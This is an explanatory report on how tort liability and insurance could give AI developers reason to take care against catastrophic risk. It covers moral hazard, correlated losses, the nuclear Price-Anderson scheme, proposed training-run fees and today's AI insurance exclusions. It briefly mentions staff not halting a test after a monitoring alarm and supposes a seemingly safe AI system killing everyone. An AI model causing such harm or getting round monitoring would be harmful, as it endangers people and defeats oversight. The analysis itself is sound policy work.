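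Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024) rejects this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

### What an insurer adds

Weil also wants developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models are. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford. This would give the insurer a say in the decision. The insurer loses money when the developer is careless, but doesn't share the profits if the developer wins the race.

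Insurers can make a customer more careful by inspecting its work, charging more for higher risks, making it pay the first part of any loss, or refusing cover unless it follows certain practices. They also sometimes fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

But insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Shavell describes an electricity company with $200 million in assets that has to buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, the company may spend less on training than it would if its own assets were at risk. An AI insurer could check that a developer has monitoring software, but it would have more trouble checking whether staff will stop a test when the software raises an alarm. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff did not stop a test after such an alarm.

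Judgment-proof companies, which can't pay in full for the harm they might cause, have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. For example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A legal requirement to insure solves this problem, but it works well only if insurers can see how careful their customers are.

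### What an insurer needs

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner's 1982 criteria for whether a risk can be insured. These include that losses should be random and assessable, and that the largest possible loss should be limited. AI catastrophes meet these criteria poorly, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a premium and the largest loss could exceed the wealth of the whole insurance industry.

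Insurers also rely on their customers having accidents at different times. An insurer might have 1,000 business customers, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $10 million because its AI system fails. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that it pays more than $200 million is below 0.2%. If all the customers use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion.

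*The coverage gap*, a newsletter on AI, reports that an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but feared a fault in one widely used model that would lead to thousands of claims at once.

European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, which means planning for the worst year in 200. A disaster with a 0.2% annual chance, or one in 500, is rarer than that, so an insurer could meet the standard and still be unable to pay for the disaster.

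Weil says that existing insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. If the developer in the first example bought such a policy on top of its own $100 billion, the developer and its insurer would together have $110 billion at stake. The safety measure would then save them $0.88 billion a year, which is still less than it costs.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) traces the solution to the 1950s, when the government wanted private companies to build reactors whose accidents could cost far more than those companies could pay. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the three layers that now pay for an accident:

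1. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million.
2. The nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion.
3. The government deals with anything above that, although the act leaves Congress to decide how.

The act caps the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes. The cap made nuclear power affordable to insure, and the second layer gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of all the others. But a cap also reduces the loss the industry bears. If liability for the $1 trillion disaster were capped at $13.5 billion, the $1 billion measure would save the whole industry only $108 million a year.

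*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a version of this system for AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable for certain catastrophic accidents, and they would have to insure themselves up to a cap. Trout argues that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so the cap should be well above those assets. He thinks raising it far beyond about $200 billion would mainly reduce AI development rather than make developers more careful. If $200 billion were fully insured and premiums matched the risk, the safety measure would save a developer $1.6 billion a year, so the developer would adopt it.

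Nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants, and the operators' own mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. Trout considers this good evidence that insurers can act as regulators when the risks are extreme. The insurers' effect is hard to separate from the nuclear regulator's, though. The government's own fees did little to encourage care because it charged a fixed rate per unit of power output, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with a plant of the same size.

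AI would also be harder to fit into such a scheme. Insurers and developers could disagree about what counts as an AI incident, and *Catastrophic Liability* acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a nuclear accident.

For losses beyond any insurer's means, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each training run, based on its risk. To estimate that risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly, as long as each expects most of the others to do the same. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $10 billion a year in the first example, falling to $2 billion with the safety measure. The company would pay it whether or not a near miss occurred. Trout admits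 that researchers have tested the survey method only a little, and nobody could check its estimates of extinction risk against experience.

### AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

The insurance that developers can buy is much smaller. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to the Wall Street Journal story. If such a policy covered the $1 trillion disaster, the $1 billion safety measure would reduce Munich Re's expected payments by $400,000 a year, which is about the largest discount it could offer. The head of the AI insurer Testudo said the largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

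Some ordinary business insurance policies may pay for AI accidents because they don't exclude them. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) gives the example of discrimination by an AI hiring tool, which a policy on employment disputes may cover. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are in policies that neither include nor exclude AI explicitly.

AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, although AIG said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard policy wording for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One, form CG 40 47, applies to bodily injury and property damage as well as harm from advertising. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes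 a much broader exclusion from Berkley, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity".

The new exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI, and they matter less for catastrophes than they seem to. Trout notes that existing policies almost certainly already exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures. Their limits on each claim are also far too low to cover a catastrophe.

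The market could still grow. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in autumn 2026 to oppose the exclusions, and said it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Even a small policy can be useful, because the insurer may test the developer's model before selling the policy.

David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurance could also strengthen the September 2026 accord. If a company's internal team reported a safety problem, an insurer might later cite the report to refuse to cover the directors' personal liability. That would give directors a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to want it kept out of writing.

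Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses. If it promised to do so unconditionally, developers would bear even less of the harm they might cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore recommends that the government ask for security measures, disclosure or contributions in return.

### Fines that pay informers

Extinction Bounties, an advocacy website, proposes fining developers before any accident through "fine-insured bounties". The law would prohibit dangerous AI development and set fines equal to the expected harm. The first person to expose a violation would receive the fine. Developers would have to insure against these fines, so insurers would want to audit developers closely.

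The proposal rewards employees for reporting a danger, while current whistleblower laws mostly protect them from punishment. But its definition of a violation is deliberately vague, which would make the fines difficult to insure and invite false accusations. Engineers who could become rich by reporting each other might also stop discussing mistakes openly. According to the website, even a fine of all the money in the world might be lenient, but no developer or insurer could pay it.

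### What money can't do

Compensation for harm requires someone to pay, someone to receive the money and a court to enforce payment. If an AI disaster killed a million people, survivors and courts would remain, but at $10 million a life the loss would be $10 trillion, and the developer could pay only a small part. If the disaster destroyed the legal system, nobody could order the developer to pay. Human extinction would leave neither a payer nor a claimant, and Trout observes that governments are also judgment-proof against it, meaning that damages could not be collected from them.

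Raising the penalty for a catastrophe has no effect once it exceeds what the developer can pay. A developer with $100 billion loses the same amount whether damages are set at $1 trillion or $100 trillion. Near-miss awards, training fees and bounties avoid this problem because the developer pays them before a catastrophe, while there are still courts and people. But they all depend on an estimate of a disaster that nobody has seen, and an estimate that is too low might not be discovered until it is too late to correct.

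Even an accurate charge can't prevent an honest mistake. Weil told AXRP that a developer might release a system that looked safe on all the available evidence, and it might then kill everyone. He thought no policy short of a ban on building such systems would solve that problem.
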